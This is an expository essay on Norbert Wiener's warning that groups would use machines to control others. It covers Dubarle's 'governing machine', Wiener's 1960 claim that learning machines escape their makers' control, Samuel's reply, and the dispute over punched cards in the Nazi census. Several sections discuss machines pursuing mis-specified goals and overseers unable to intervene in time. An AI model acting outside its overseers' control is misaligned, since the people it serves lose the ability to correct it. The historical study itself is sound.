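# Norbert Wiener's warning that small groups would use helpless machines to control everyone else

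## Wiener's warning and the terms needed to read it

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, warned that computing machines, "though helpless by themselves", might be used by one person or a group "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". He did not expect the machines to seize power on their own. In the same sentence, he also warned that political leaders might govern, without using machines, by techniques so narrow and so indifferent to what people are capable of that an engineer could have designed them.

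Either of these claims could be true without the other. The first danger is that a person or a group uses machines to increase its control over other people. Suppose the owner of a warehouse buys software that searches every message her thousand employees send at work and lists the ones who mention a union. Without it, she would need a roomful of supervisors to read the messages, and any of them might warn a friend or deliberately lose a page. Each supervisor would be a human check, meaning a point at which a person can refuse or correct a decision before it takes effect. The software removes these checks because it does the supervisors' work and can't object to it.

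The second danger is that rulers use political methods so rigid that they might as well be machinery, whether or not a machine is involved. Suppose a head teacher decrees that any pupil who arrives late ten times must leave the school. One girl is late because she takes her brother to a clinic before class. Her teacher and the school secretary know this, but they fill in the expulsion form anyway because it has no space for a reason. Wiener thought it mattered little what the machinery was made of. He called bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood" whenever they used people as cogs and levers rather than as responsible human beings.

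The two dangers can occur together, as when a government runs a rigid rule on a computer, but they need different remedies. If a court takes away the warehouse owner's software, she is back where she started, but removing the school's computers would not help the girl.

The quoted words come from the book's second edition, published in 1954, near the end of a chapter that also describes a chess-playing machine and a device that lets deaf people feel speech on their fingers. Wiener was answering a 1948 newspaper article in which a French friar, Dominique Dubarle, imagined a governing machine, a computer that gathers data on a population, predicts its behavior and chooses policy. The safe date for the exact wording is 1954, because the chapter mixes older material with new. One passage discusses devices that other inventors had built since the first edition, and the paragraph after the warning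 mentions developments of the 1950s.

The worry is older than that. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to the 1989 reprint, quotes Wiener in the first edition, from 1950, calling the whole book "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings". That edition's closing pages described a new rigidity growing in the United States, with the FBI as political censor, loyalty oaths for teachers and inquisitions by congressional committees. This is close to the second danger, though no computer was involved. The second edition, from 1954, largely dropped those pages. Heims finds this unsurprising, because security hearings humiliated the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that year, but he misses the bluntness of the original.

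### Wiener's war work and his refusal

Wiener (1894–1964) was the son of a Harvard professor of Slavic languages. He earned his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War he worked on a problem in anti-aircraft fire. A bomber moves a long way in the time a shell takes to reach it, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be, which requires a person or machine to forecast its path.

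A pilot who could dodge entirely at will would defeat any forecast. Real pilots cannot. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out or breaks up the aircraft, the controls act with a delay, and a frightened man tends to fly the way his instructors drilled him. The path already flown therefore carries information about the path to come. Wiener and his partner Julian Bigelow treated the problem as one of statistical prediction, which means estimating what will happen next from regularities in what has happened before. If $f(t)$ is the plane's position now and $h$ is the shell's flight time, the apparatus has to produce an estimate $\hat f(t+h)$ from past positions alone. Wiener looked for the method that makes the average squared miss as small as possible:

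$$\overline{\bigl(f(t+h)-\hat f(t+h)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring stops overshoots from cancelling undershoots, and it makes a large miss count for much more than a small one. Given the statistics of the flight paths, Wiener could work out the best predictor explicitly. But an apparatus tuned to forecast smooth paths very well reacted violently to small irregularities, and the right compromise depended on how irregular the paths were. He also doubted that the method would carry over to whole societies. In 1947 he argued that a good statistic needs a long run of data under steady conditions, and that social conditions do not stay steady. For example, he saw little use in combining data on the economics of steel from before and after a new process transforms the industry.

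According to The New York Review of Books, the military put a rival system from Bell into operation, and the Wiener–Bigelow predictor never saw combat. Neither was accurate enough at first to bring down aircraft reliably, but the Bell system was good enough once the proximity fuse, which explodes a shell near its target without a direct hit, became available in 1944. The project still matters to Wiener's warning because he had tried to use a machine to predict how a human being would act under pressure.

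The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki outraged Wiener. When a research scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked for a copy of one of his wartime papers, Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter of refusal in January 1947. He wrote that the bombings had shown that handing over scientific information is not necessarily innocent. He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He also wrote that the scientists on the bomb project had ended up giving unlimited powers to the people they least trusted to use them. He said he would publish nothing further that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

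The letter did little to hinder missile-building, as Wiener acknowledged in it. The paper was government property, so the company could apply to the government and would get it with enough effort. He called his protest *pro forma* and sent it to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves what to do if they received a similar request. It is an early example of how little one person's refusal can prevent when the same material is available elsewhere.

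The year after the letter, Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which founded the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Tangherlini (2008), in *A brief etymology of cybernetics*, points out that the word already had political uses. Plato had used the Greek word it comes from, meaning steersman or governor, in connection with governance, and the French physicist Ampère had used *cybernétique* for the art of government. In the book's introduction, written in Mexico City in 1947, Wiener said that he and his colleagues were contributing to the concentration of power, and that power gathers "in the hands of the most unscrupulous". He saw some hope that the new science would also improve people's understanding of society, but he called that hope very slight.

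Wiener made the remark about the unscrupulous in brackets and gave no argument for it, so it should not count for much as evidence. If he was right, though, the first danger is more serious. Showing that a machine's present owner is decent would give little reassurance, because someone less decent will probably have it later.

It is also in tension with his letter. Ten months after publishing that refusal, he wrote that scientists could not choose to suppress the new techniques, because doing so would only leave them to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He thought scientists could only make sure that a large public understood the work, and keep their own research in fields remote from war, such as physiology. He had also approached the trade unions. One or two senior people in the C.I.O., an American union federation, listened sympathetically, but it went no further.

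Heims writes that Wiener avoided any government or corporate money that might compromise him and resigned from the National Academy of Sciences to protect his independence. Most of his scientific colleagues thought him eccentric on these questions, although Albert Einstein considered his attitude to the military exemplary. Wiener did, however, stay at his institute, which was heavily involved in military research.

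### Feedback, games, language models and agents

Feedback means using the measured result of one action to correct the next. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. A correction that is too strong overshoots. For example, a badly adjusted steering engine will swing a ship's rudder from side to side in wider and wider arcs until the engine breaks down.

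Wiener applied the idea to institutions as well. In the first edition of his book, he criticised organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he ascribed to fascists and to strong men in business and government. Such an organisation cuts off its own feedback, so its leaders, like the head teacher with the ten-lateness rule, have no good way of learning that an order went wrong.

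Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road are in such a game, because the best price for each depends on what the other charges. Wiener had in mind the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, in which each player or coalition looks for its best strategy, assuming that its opponents are doing the same. He reported that government agencies already intended to use the theory for military purposes.

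Large language models, which belong to a later period, are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, write and converse. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of each passage in an enormous quantity of writing, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. This is the same principle of statistical prediction that was used for aircraft positions, applied to words. Further training then makes the model follow instructions.

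An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Usually a language model runs in a loop. The model writes out an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. This loop is feedback in Wiener's sense. A user can hand an agent a whole job, whereas earlier software needed a person to connect the steps.

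### What "helpless" means

Wiener's word "helpless" is easy to misread as "feeble". He did not fear that the governing machine would take control by itself, because it was too crude to show a thousandth part of the independent, purposeful behaviour of a human being. If "helpless" meant feeble, engineers could make the word obsolete by building a better machine.

Another reading keeps the warning interesting once machines are strong. On this reading, a helpless machine is one that has no aims of its own and does only what people use it to do, however strong it is. A crane that lifts forty tonnes is helpless in this sense, because its operator decides where the load goes. The warehouse owner's software is also helpless, though it may find union members far better than any supervisor could.

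Learning does not change that, although it complicates the phrase "only what people use it to do". Wiener distinguished constraints, which are built into a machine and cannot change, from preferences, which are statistical leanings that leave other behaviour possible. If the rules of chess are constraints, a learning machine can keep revising its tactics but will never make an illegal move. If the builder leaves the rules open to learning, the machine may turn without notice into one that does a totally different task. Wiener added that a learning machine is in no way obliged to decide as its users would have decided.

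So a machine can produce results its owner didn't expect. Suppose the warehouse owner trains her software on the records of people she has dismissed, many of whom happened to work nights. The software may start listing night workers, whether or not they have union ties. This would surprise her and harm some of her staff, but it would happen because the program found a pattern in her records, not because it had acquired any ambition.

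AI agents fit the definition a little less easily, since an agent does have a goal in the ordinary sense. If a user gave it that goal, the agent is still helpless in the sense used here, however many steps it takes unsupervised. An aim of its own would be one that nobody gave it and that it pursued against the wishes of the people in charge of it. People dispute whether any AI system has had such an aim, but Wiener's first danger does not depend on the answer, because it concerns machines that have none.

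Wiener's warning depends on whether a helpless machine can change who holds power, and if so, by what steps. There is a reasonable argument that it cannot. A tool with no aims adds to whatever its users already have, and other people can usually get the tool too. The warehouse employees have their own software, and they may organise faster than the owner can search. On this view, the owner was already powerful before she bought anything, and the machine matters little.

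On the other side of the argument, a machine can shift power if one party can afford it and the other cannot, or if it takes over work that people used to be able to refuse, even if the machine itself favours no one. With enough money for wages, the owner could have hired people to read all those messages in 1950, but she would have depended on them, and now she does not. Anyone who claims that a machine has shifted power in this way should be able to say who used it, what it newly allowed them to do, and whose refusal would once have stopped them.

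## Dubarle's governing machine and the replies of Wiener and Samuel, 1948 to 1964

Dominique Dubarle, the friar whose article prompted Wiener's warning, was a theologian with a keen interest in logic. *Le Monde* printed his piece on 28 December 1948, nine weeks after *Cybernetics* came out, under a headline that ended "towards the governing machine". Most of it explained the new calculating machines to newspaper readers, and only the last third dealt with government. In *La machine à gouverner*, the French philosopher Triclot (2010) attributes the quick review to the book's publication in Paris as well as in the United States. Dubarle had little to extrapolate from. Triclot points out that almost no machines we would now call computers existed then, and certainly none in France.

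### From a chess player to a state

*Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to digital technology, reprints Dubarle's article in full. The French is worth checking because the English translation in Wiener's book has several errors.

Dubarle began with machines that already worked. The big American calculators, which took up more than a hundred square metres of floor, could work out a shell's trajectory in thirty seconds, less time than the shell needs to land. A skilled human calculator needed at least two days. He then added other devices, some real and some only planned: a reading aid for the blind, an automatic search of the world's libraries, the anti-aircraft predictor, a machine to run a postal cheque office, and a chess player that never misses a mate in three moves. He thought all these machines collect data, work through a set problem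 and arrive at a solution, which they can carry out if necessary. The solution can be either a decision or a piece of knowledge.

According to Triclot, the reading aid, the predictor and the chess player on this list come from Wiener's book, and the library search and the cheque office come from a February 1948 article by Louis Couffignal. Couffignal ran a French state laboratory for mechanical calculation and wanted to build a computer organised like an office full of clerks. So Dubarle had probably read about this design not long before he imagined a machine running an administration.

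Dubarle next imagined a machine for government that gathers one kind of information, for example about production and the market. From these data it would work out how the situation will most probably develop, given the average psychology of human beings and the *mesures* that it is possible to take at that moment. Wiener translated the last phrase as the quantities that it is possible to measure. The French more naturally means the steps a government could take, and Triclot also reads policy into the passage. Dubarle's machine therefore compares policies, while the one in Wiener's translation only forecasts. For example, Dubarle's machine could estimate what bread will cost in June if the government caps the price, if it does nothing, and under each of its other options, which is close to choosing a policy.

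Dubarle conceded that human affairs allow only probable answers, never certain ones, so a governing machine would have to reason in probabilities, which the calculators of 1948 did not do. But he thought two existing designs showed that such a machine was possible in principle. The anti-aircraft predictor forecasts what a human being will do, and a chess machine picks a good decision in a contest with an opponent. Neither is strong evidence that a machine could govern a whole country, because a pilot under fire has only a few seconds and an aircraft that can only turn so fast, and the rules of chess stay fixed throughout a game.

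Dubarle then treated politics as a game in the game-theory sense, with incomplete rules, a fairly large number of leading players and a lot of data. He wrote that a state with a governing machine would be "le meneur le plus avisé", the shrewdest leader in every part of the game, and the only one able to co-ordinate all the partial decisions. Wiener's English version has "best-informed player", which omits the sense of good judgement.

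From that position, Dubarle wrote, the state could force every other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation according to the plan, without using violence from outside the game. For example, a mill owner might plan to ignore the official price of flour. The state, already knowing his stocks, his debts and his customers' orders, could move grain and credit to his competitors before he had decided. He would then have to join the plan or close the mill. Dubarle added that admirers of the "meilleur des mondes" had plenty to dream about. The joke is lost in English because *Le Meilleur des mondes* is the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

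### Ten citizens and a plan

Dubarle gave no worked example, so what follows is an invented one. Ten citizens each decide separately whether to comply with a plan or resist it. Anyone who complies gets 3. Anyone who resists gets 5 if at least six of the ten resist, and 0 if fewer do. Take one citizen, and let $p$ be her estimate of the chance that at least five of the other nine will resist. If she complies she gets 3 for certain. If she resists she can expect

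$$5 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = 5p$$

which beats 3 only when $p$ is above 0.6. She resists only if she is more than 60% sure of five others.

All ten would do better by resisting together, since each would get 5 instead of 3. But if everyone complies, a lone resister drops from 3 to 0, and if everyone resists, a lone defector drops from 5 to 3, so both outcomes are stable. Which one happens depends on what the citizens believe about each other, not on the payoffs alone.

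Fairly small changes in belief are enough to switch a citizen from resisting to complying. Suppose each citizen thinks each neighbour is 60% likely to resist, and that the neighbours decide independently. The chance that at least five of the nine resist is then about 73%, so she resists. If she thinks each neighbour is only 50% likely to resist, the chance falls to 50% and she complies. She switches at about 54%. A state can therefore get compliance without using force or changing anyone's private opinions. It only has to keep the ten people unsure of one another, perhaps by suppressing a poll or closing the café where they would have shared their views.

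A governing machine would help the state by giving it knowledge that the citizens lack. Officials could learn that nine of the ten would gladly join in, and keep this secret. But a censor with paper files could do the same for ten people, so the machine may matter only when there are ten million.

The example also shows a gap in Dubarle's claim about violence, because he did not ask who sets the payoffs. Somebody has fixed the payoff for failed resistance at 0. If that 0 stands for a lost job or a prison cell, there is force behind the game even though the state never has to use it.

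### Why Dubarle thought it would not come soon

Dubarle wrote that, "fortunately perhaps", the governing machine was not for the very near future. One obstacle was the volume of information to collect and process quickly. The other was the stability of the forecast, which he thought people could not seriously hope to master. In politics the rules are incomplete and change during play, partly because the game creates new situations and partly because the players react to each result. If a ministry announces a sugar shortage for March, for example, people will buy early and empty the shops in February.

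Dubarle's evidence was the American presidential election eight weeks earlier, which Harry Truman won after the Gallup poll predicted he would lose. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the poll could have failed for different reasons. If voters changed their minds late, the failure would support Dubarle's point about rules that shift during play. But the pollsters may have questioned the wrong sample of people, which better sampling would fix. Dubarle didn't say which he thought had happened.

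Dubarle then named the only two conditions that, as far as he could judge, could make the forecast stable. The first is that most of the players are sufficiently unaware of what is going on. The players who do understand can exploit this, and can even organise a way to paralyse the others' awareness. (Wiener's translation has "ignorance", but Dubarle's *inconscience* also covers people who have the facts but don't realise there is a game.) The second is that people are willing enough to leave the decisions to one or a few leaders, who receive arbitrary privileges for the sake of stability.

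For the ten citizens, the first condition means keeping them unsure of each other. The second would be met if all ten agreed to do whatever one of them announced, and the state would then have to forecast the behavior of only one person instead of ten.

Dubarle called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but the article contains no derivation, and the claim is too strong. Some forecasts about people stay accurate when everyone knows them, even without a privileged leader. Drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect other drivers to, and telling them so makes them surer to do it. A ruler can't safely publish a forecast that people would want to upset if they knew of it. On this reading, Dubarle's conditions describe what a ruler needs when the plan goes against the interests of the people in it, which is the case that worried Dubarle.

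Dubarle concluded that his century could lead to either endless turbulence or a political Leviathan that would make Thomas Hobbes's look like a pleasant joke. He thought the world risked becoming a single state in which deliberate injustice was the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness of the masses". He then suggested only that the teams creating cybernetics might take on a few serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

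### The French reception and Dubarle's retreat

In September 1950 the Paris review *Esprit* devoted an issue to cybernetics. Its new director, Albert Béguin, wrote an editorial called "The age of robots", inspired by Dubarle's *Le Monde* article. Béguin warned of an inhuman city where the only joy would be seeing everything work well, and he attacked a race of technocrats who recognised no law except measurable efficiency. Dubarle also contributed to the issue, but with less urgency than before. Triclot reports that he now wrote that the resources for an effective scientific government had hardly begun to exist, and that there was time to think about it. The other contributors, including Georges Guilbaud, who introduced game theory to France, also thought that people had promised far too much.

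This was less of a reversal than it sounds. Dubarle had already said in 1948 that the machine was some way off, and Triclot reports nothing from 1950 that answers the earlier argument about ruin and co-operation. Dubarle withdrew only the urgency. He also moved closer to the people trying to put decisions into mathematical form. He joined the first French society for cybernetics, alongside Couffignal and Guilbaud, and in the early 1960s he took part in Guilbaud's seminar on the mathematics of political and strategic problems.

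Couffignal's computer, laid out like an office, had no stored program or large memory, and its sponsors gave up on it in 1952. Triclot nevertheless argues that the governing machine, once it had lost its frightening associations, became one of the main French ideas of what a computer was for, namely managing organisations. He shows convincingly that Dubarle took material from Couffignal. His evidence that Dubarle's frightening newspaper article influenced the machines people wanted is weaker, since Dubarle and Couffignal could both have been drawing on the same long history of punched cards and office equipment.

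### Wiener's answer: the machine is already running, and it is made of people

Wiener introduced Dubarle's article after discussing chess-playing machines. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had suggested that such a machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and picks the best move. Wiener told his readers to take this suggestion seriously. He then quoted at length from Dubarle's article, which he presented as a description of the chess machine "grown up and encased in a suit of armor".

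Wiener's first answer was reassuring. The governing machine was crude, and its great weakness was that it could not yet allow for the enormous range of things people might do. Machines could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy. Entropy is a measure of disorder, and a physical system left to itself drifts towards a state in which all its parts are alike and nothing further happens. Wiener meant a society in which the statistical differences between individuals had vanished, so that one person was as good as another for making predictions. Fortunately, he wrote, society had not reached that state.

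Human variety is a weaker defence than he made it sound, because a government often doesn't need to predict anyone in particular. Suppose that each of 10,000 people has a 70% chance of obeying an order, and that they decide independently. Nobody can say what a given person will do, yet the total will almost always lie within about a hundred of 7,000. The typical deviation is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 46$$

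Individual differences mostly cancel out, but a change that affects everybody at once ruins the forecast. If a rumour lowers each person's chance of obeying from 70% to 50%, a forecast for 10,000 people will be wrong by 2,000. Dubarle identified this problem when he wrote of rules that change during play, and his account of it is better than Wiener's.

Variety does matter where the machine has to decide about individuals. An accurate average does not help the girl who is late for school because she takes her brother to a clinic. The protection that variety gives can fail if engineers build machines that cope with more of it. It can also fail without any progress in computing if rulers allow less variety, for example by limiting everyone to the same few choices.

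Wiener's other, more alarming answer was that even without Dubarle's machine, "a sort of" governing machine was essentially in operation on both sides of the Cold War. He meant a mechanical technique, derived from game theory and used by a machine-like group of men who formed policy, rather than a single apparatus that made policy itself. He thought the Russians had even improved the theory. The American version mostly assumed players of unlimited ability, while the Russians seemed to him to treat an opponent's psychological limits, especially how easily he tires, as part of the game. He cited their deeds rather than their words as evidence but described none of the deeds, and readers had to take his claim about both governments largely on trust.

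The principle behind it doesn't depend on that evidence. Wiener wrote that a person whom an organisation uses as a machine part really is one. If an official passes on whatever the procedure produces, the person at the other end gets the same result as if a relay had done it. But Wiener passed over the fact here that even a very obedient official, unlike a relay, could still refuse and act as a check, as he himself had done when he withheld his paper on prediction. Rulers who govern through machine-like people therefore run a risk that they would not run with machines.

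Wiener did agree with Dubarle that the anthropologist and the philosopher were needed. Scientists had to know what people are like and, he added, why anyone wishes to control them. He complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", by which he meant knowing what their purposes ought to be. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. Within a week or two it was clear that the man was fascinated by the mechanism and had no particular interest in the music.

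### Machines that beat their programmers

In the same chapter Wiener mentioned *Erewhon*, the novel in which Samuel Butler imagined machines conquering mankind by using people as their organs. He told readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously. But six years later, in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming "nearer and nearer".

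He had already expressed a similar idea in a 1949 text, quoted by Vice, which says that every degree of independence given to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". In 1960 he could point to an actual machine, because Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice.

A machine of this kind scores each legal move by adding up several features of the position it leads to, and plays the move with the highest score. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book of 1964, gave sample weights for three features: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Let the weights be 9, 4 and 4, and take two invented moves. Move A gains one unit of command. Move B gains one unit of mobility and two pieces. Then

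$$A = 9 \times 1 = 9, \qquad B = 4 \times 1 + 4 \times 2 = 12$$

and the machine plays B. A machine that keeps these weights for ever has a rigid style, and an opponent who finds one trick that works can repeat it indefinitely. A learning machine stops from time to time to go through its past games and asks, in effect, which weights would have gone best with winning. Suppose it settles on 10, 3 and 2. Now A scores 10 and B scores 7, so it plays A, and the old trick may fail. Nobody typed in the new weights. They came from the record of play, including the habits of the people it had played against.

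Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play such a program could play markedly better than the man who wrote it. He concluded that these machines "most definitely escape" from the completely effective control of their makers. He was attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and the comforting conclusion many drew from it, that a machine must always stay subject to human interference. He granted that, given time, people could perhaps understand any machine they build. But he argued that a machine may finish its task long before anybody understands how it is doing the task, and that criticism is useless by then.

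A person can lose to a program at checkers and still control it. Samuel could have switched the computer off at any moment, so Wiener's argument needs a further step, which he supplied with the idea of feedback. A switch can prevent a disaster only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared the human overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he no longer senses the position of his body. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop production at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he learns of the unsaleable stock six months too late.

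Nuclear war was the example that worried Wiener most. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine learns from a record of past games. No such record exists for nuclear war, and gathering enough experience to program the machine would probably wipe out humanity first. The programmers would have to train it on war games instead. If the rules for victory in the game did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points with a strategy that destroyed the country. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

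Wiener compared the predicament to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and completely subservient, but these aims conflict. He imagined clever Greek slaves in Rome who must often have ruled their duller masters. The comparison is the weakest part of the article, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own, while a machine such as the checkers program may be hard to predict without wanting anything.

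Wiener's 1960 argument fits awkwardly with his earlier warning about people who use machines to control others. If a learning machine slips out of its owner's effective control, it is a less dependable instrument for a ruler than an ordinary tool. It still endangers everyone else, since a ruler's badly stated purpose can ruin the ruled as thoroughly as a well-stated one. But many readers took away a simpler story of machines against mankind, which leaves out the people who own the machines. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats Wiener's article as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines in that decade, and sums it up as Butler's fictional fear turning into reality. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune* in October 1964, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

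### Samuel's refutation

On 16 September 1960, *Science* published a reply by Samuel, whose own program had been Wiener's best evidence. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives the core of it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

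Samuel was right that the machines of 1960 had no will, and Wiener had invited the objection by writing about genies and Greek slaves. But most of Wiener's argument requires only a machine whose behaviour its makers can't foresee in time. Samuel left out that possibility when he offered a choice between believing in magic and believing that human will is an illusion. Yet his own reply allows for it, since the subsidiary intentions that a program derives by rule from the programmer's instructions may include some that the programmer never thought of.

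In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener granted that in one sense the designer has built all of the machine's intelligence into it. But he argued that a designer who had also foreseen all its new habits should have had no trouble beating it, and Samuel's checkers program, after a day or so of training, beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period. Wiener acknowledged that Samuel, who said he was no expert at checkers to begin with, could beat the program again after further instruction and practice.

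Samuel had shown that the program's behaviour came from instructions and data. This is compatible with what Wiener had shown, that knowing the instructions did not enable their author to predict the play. But Wiener overestimated how good the program was. He thought that it had already nearly destroyed the interest of checkers, and that with a little more work on the end of the game it might approach master level. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program was a milestone that fell short of the claims made for it, and it left a false impression that checkers was a solved game, so researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* reports that a later program, Chinook, which worked quite differently from Samuel's, lost a 1992 match to the champion Marion Tinsley by four games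 to two, with 33 draws. It took the title two years later only because illness forced Tinsley to withdraw after six more draws. Wiener's overestimate does not undermine his narrower claim about foresight, since even a mediocre player can surprise its author.

Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when the editor of Wiener's collected works asked him to comment on an earlier paper on automatic machinery. In draft remarks, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. But he quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 view that the danger in machines comes from no independent will and is merely the embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he called that conclusion still valid. He objected to blaming the computer for people's failings.

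But this is very close to the first danger. If every intention in a machine belongs to a human being, then a machine that helps to oppress people does so because somebody intended it, or at least gave the instructions. So Samuel's premise gives no reason to think that people won't use machines this way. The French civil servant Lucien Kalfon started from much the same premise in a 1980 article in *Le Monde*, which Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. Kalfon wrote that a machine is capable of everything except scheming, and that people always write the questions it answers. But he still feared that officials would hide behind the machine's supposed infallibility, in a country that had 120,000 automated files and where the average person appeared in two hundred of them.

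### *God and Golem, Inc.* and the subordinate who never answers back

Wiener's 1964 book, which grew out of lectures at Yale and a seminar near Paris, is mostly about religion and machines, but it also contains his most useful addition to Dubarle. Wiener wrote that a game-playing machine can take over any function, provided there is a clear and objective test of success. Checkers has such a test, because there is no doubt about who has won, even when there is great doubt about how to win. Without one, the activity is like the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hoops walk about and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so winning has no meaning and nobody can learn a successful policy.

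Government has no ready test of that kind. Before Dubarle's machine could choose a policy, somebody would have to decide what counts as success, such as steel output, the price of bread or the number of people who say they are content. The machine would then pursue that goal literally. Wiener warned that a machine set to win a war game will aim for victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its makers have written survival into the definition of victory. Dubarle had written of the state as one player with one purpose. In practice, the few people who defined success would make the country's most important political decision before the machine was switched on, and they might do it in a technical document that hardly anybody reads.

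Wiener also described the sort of person who would want such a machine. This "gadget worshiper", he said, existed under both free enterprise and communism. He is impatient with human beings because they are undependable and unpredictable. One can recognise him by his subordinates, who are meek, self-effacing and not much use once they are no longer carrying out his ideas. He is delighted when he finds that machines can take over some of their work, because he at last has an efficient, subservient subordinate that is "never talking back".

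This comes closer than anything in the 1954 edition to explaining why a machine without aims might be more useful to a ruler than an obedient staff. Even a meek subordinate can give his employer a questioning look, which a machine can't do. The critic Lewis Mumford made a similar argument the same year. As Hong recounts, Mumford wrote that the technology of authoritarian rule had always had one serious weakness, its dependence on people who resist and sometimes disobey, and that automation had finally overcome it. That claim was premature in 1964, because computers still needed many attendants, who could refuse to work.

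Wiener suspected a second motive, the wish to escape blame. He saw it in shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat, in the officer who puts some blank cartridges among the live ones he hands to a firing squad, and in Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps and pleaded at his trial that he had followed orders. An official who does not want to be responsible for a dangerous decision can similarly leave it to a machine that its users do not fully understand and take to be objective. But Eichmann had hidden behind human superiors, and Wiener named no official who had handed a decision to a machine to avoid blame. He admitted in the book that this motive is hard to establish in any concrete case. In an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he attributed the danger that machines would get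 the upper hand to something more ordinary, "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do.

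## Punched cards and simulated voters, 1933 to 1973

While Wiener and Samuel argued about a program that could learn, most government offices relied on punched-card machines that could only sort and count. The American engineer Herman Hollerith introduced them for the US census of 1890. According to the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine, war ministries from Sweden to Yugoslavia later ordered their own in response to German expansion. These machines had no aims or intelligence, so any power they gave their users must have come from something very simple.

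### How a sorter finds people

A clerk reads a census form and punches the answers into a card. Each column on the card stands for a question, and the position of the hole gives the answer. A sorting machine reads one column of every card and drops each card into the pocket for its answer, and a tabulating machine counts the results. A 1933 photograph in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* shows women at work in the German census office, where a board gives 3 as the code for Jews. To pick out Jewish tailors, the operator sorts all the cards on the religion column, then sorts the cards from pocket 3 on the column for trade.

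The machine saves less work than one might think. Suppose a town has 60,000 people and a sorter reads 400 cards a minute. One sort takes two and a half hours. A clerk who reads one line of a paper list every second needs nearly 17 hours, but she can start at once, whereas somebody has to punch the cards first. At 200 cards an hour, that takes 300 hours. For $n$ separate questions about the town, the two methods take equally long when

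$$300 + 2.5n = 16.7n, \qquad n \approx 21$$

These round figures are invented, but they show that an office should punch cards if it will keep asking new questions about the same people, and use the list if it has only one question.

Census cards also usually carried no names. An official could use the pile from pocket 3 to count the Jews in a district, but to find any of them he still needed the original forms or another list of names and addresses.

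### The German censuses and the dispute about them

The German machines came from Dehomag, in which IBM had held a 90% stake since 1922, according to the statistics magazine Significance. The same type of equipment processed the censuses of 1933 and 1939. The 1939 census also recorded "race" as the Nuremberg Laws defined it, so officials could count people as Jews whatever religion they professed.

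Some writers say the machines played a large part in what followed. The best-known account is Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust*. Gizmodo's *How IBM Technology Jump Started the Holocaust* stresses that Dehomag's engineers had to design each system for its job, including one to register Jews. In *The Nazi Census*, Aly and Roth trace how machines helped collect data on Germans in general and then on Jews and other minorities. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Hollerith Machine* calls the 1939 census the basis for a national register of Jews.

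In *Locating the victims*, Kistermann (1997) argued instead that punched cards and census work played no role in finding people. His title echoes *Locating the victim* (Luebke and Milton 1994), an overview of census-taking and persecution in Nazi Germany. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum largely agrees with Kistermann. It says that the Germans and their collaborators found Jews through the membership lists of Jewish communities, parish registers, tax and police records, and neighbours who pointed out houses or denounced people for a reward. About 4.5 million of the 6 million victims lived in Poland, the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union, where this technology was absent and many Jews lived in mostly Jewish communities that were easy to locate.

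That last point is very hard to answer. The machines' custom design is evidence about what Dehomag's engineers knew, which matters for their guilt, but it doesn't show that the police used the output to find anyone. Even if the 1939 forms were used to compile a national register, clerks could have copied the names from them by hand.

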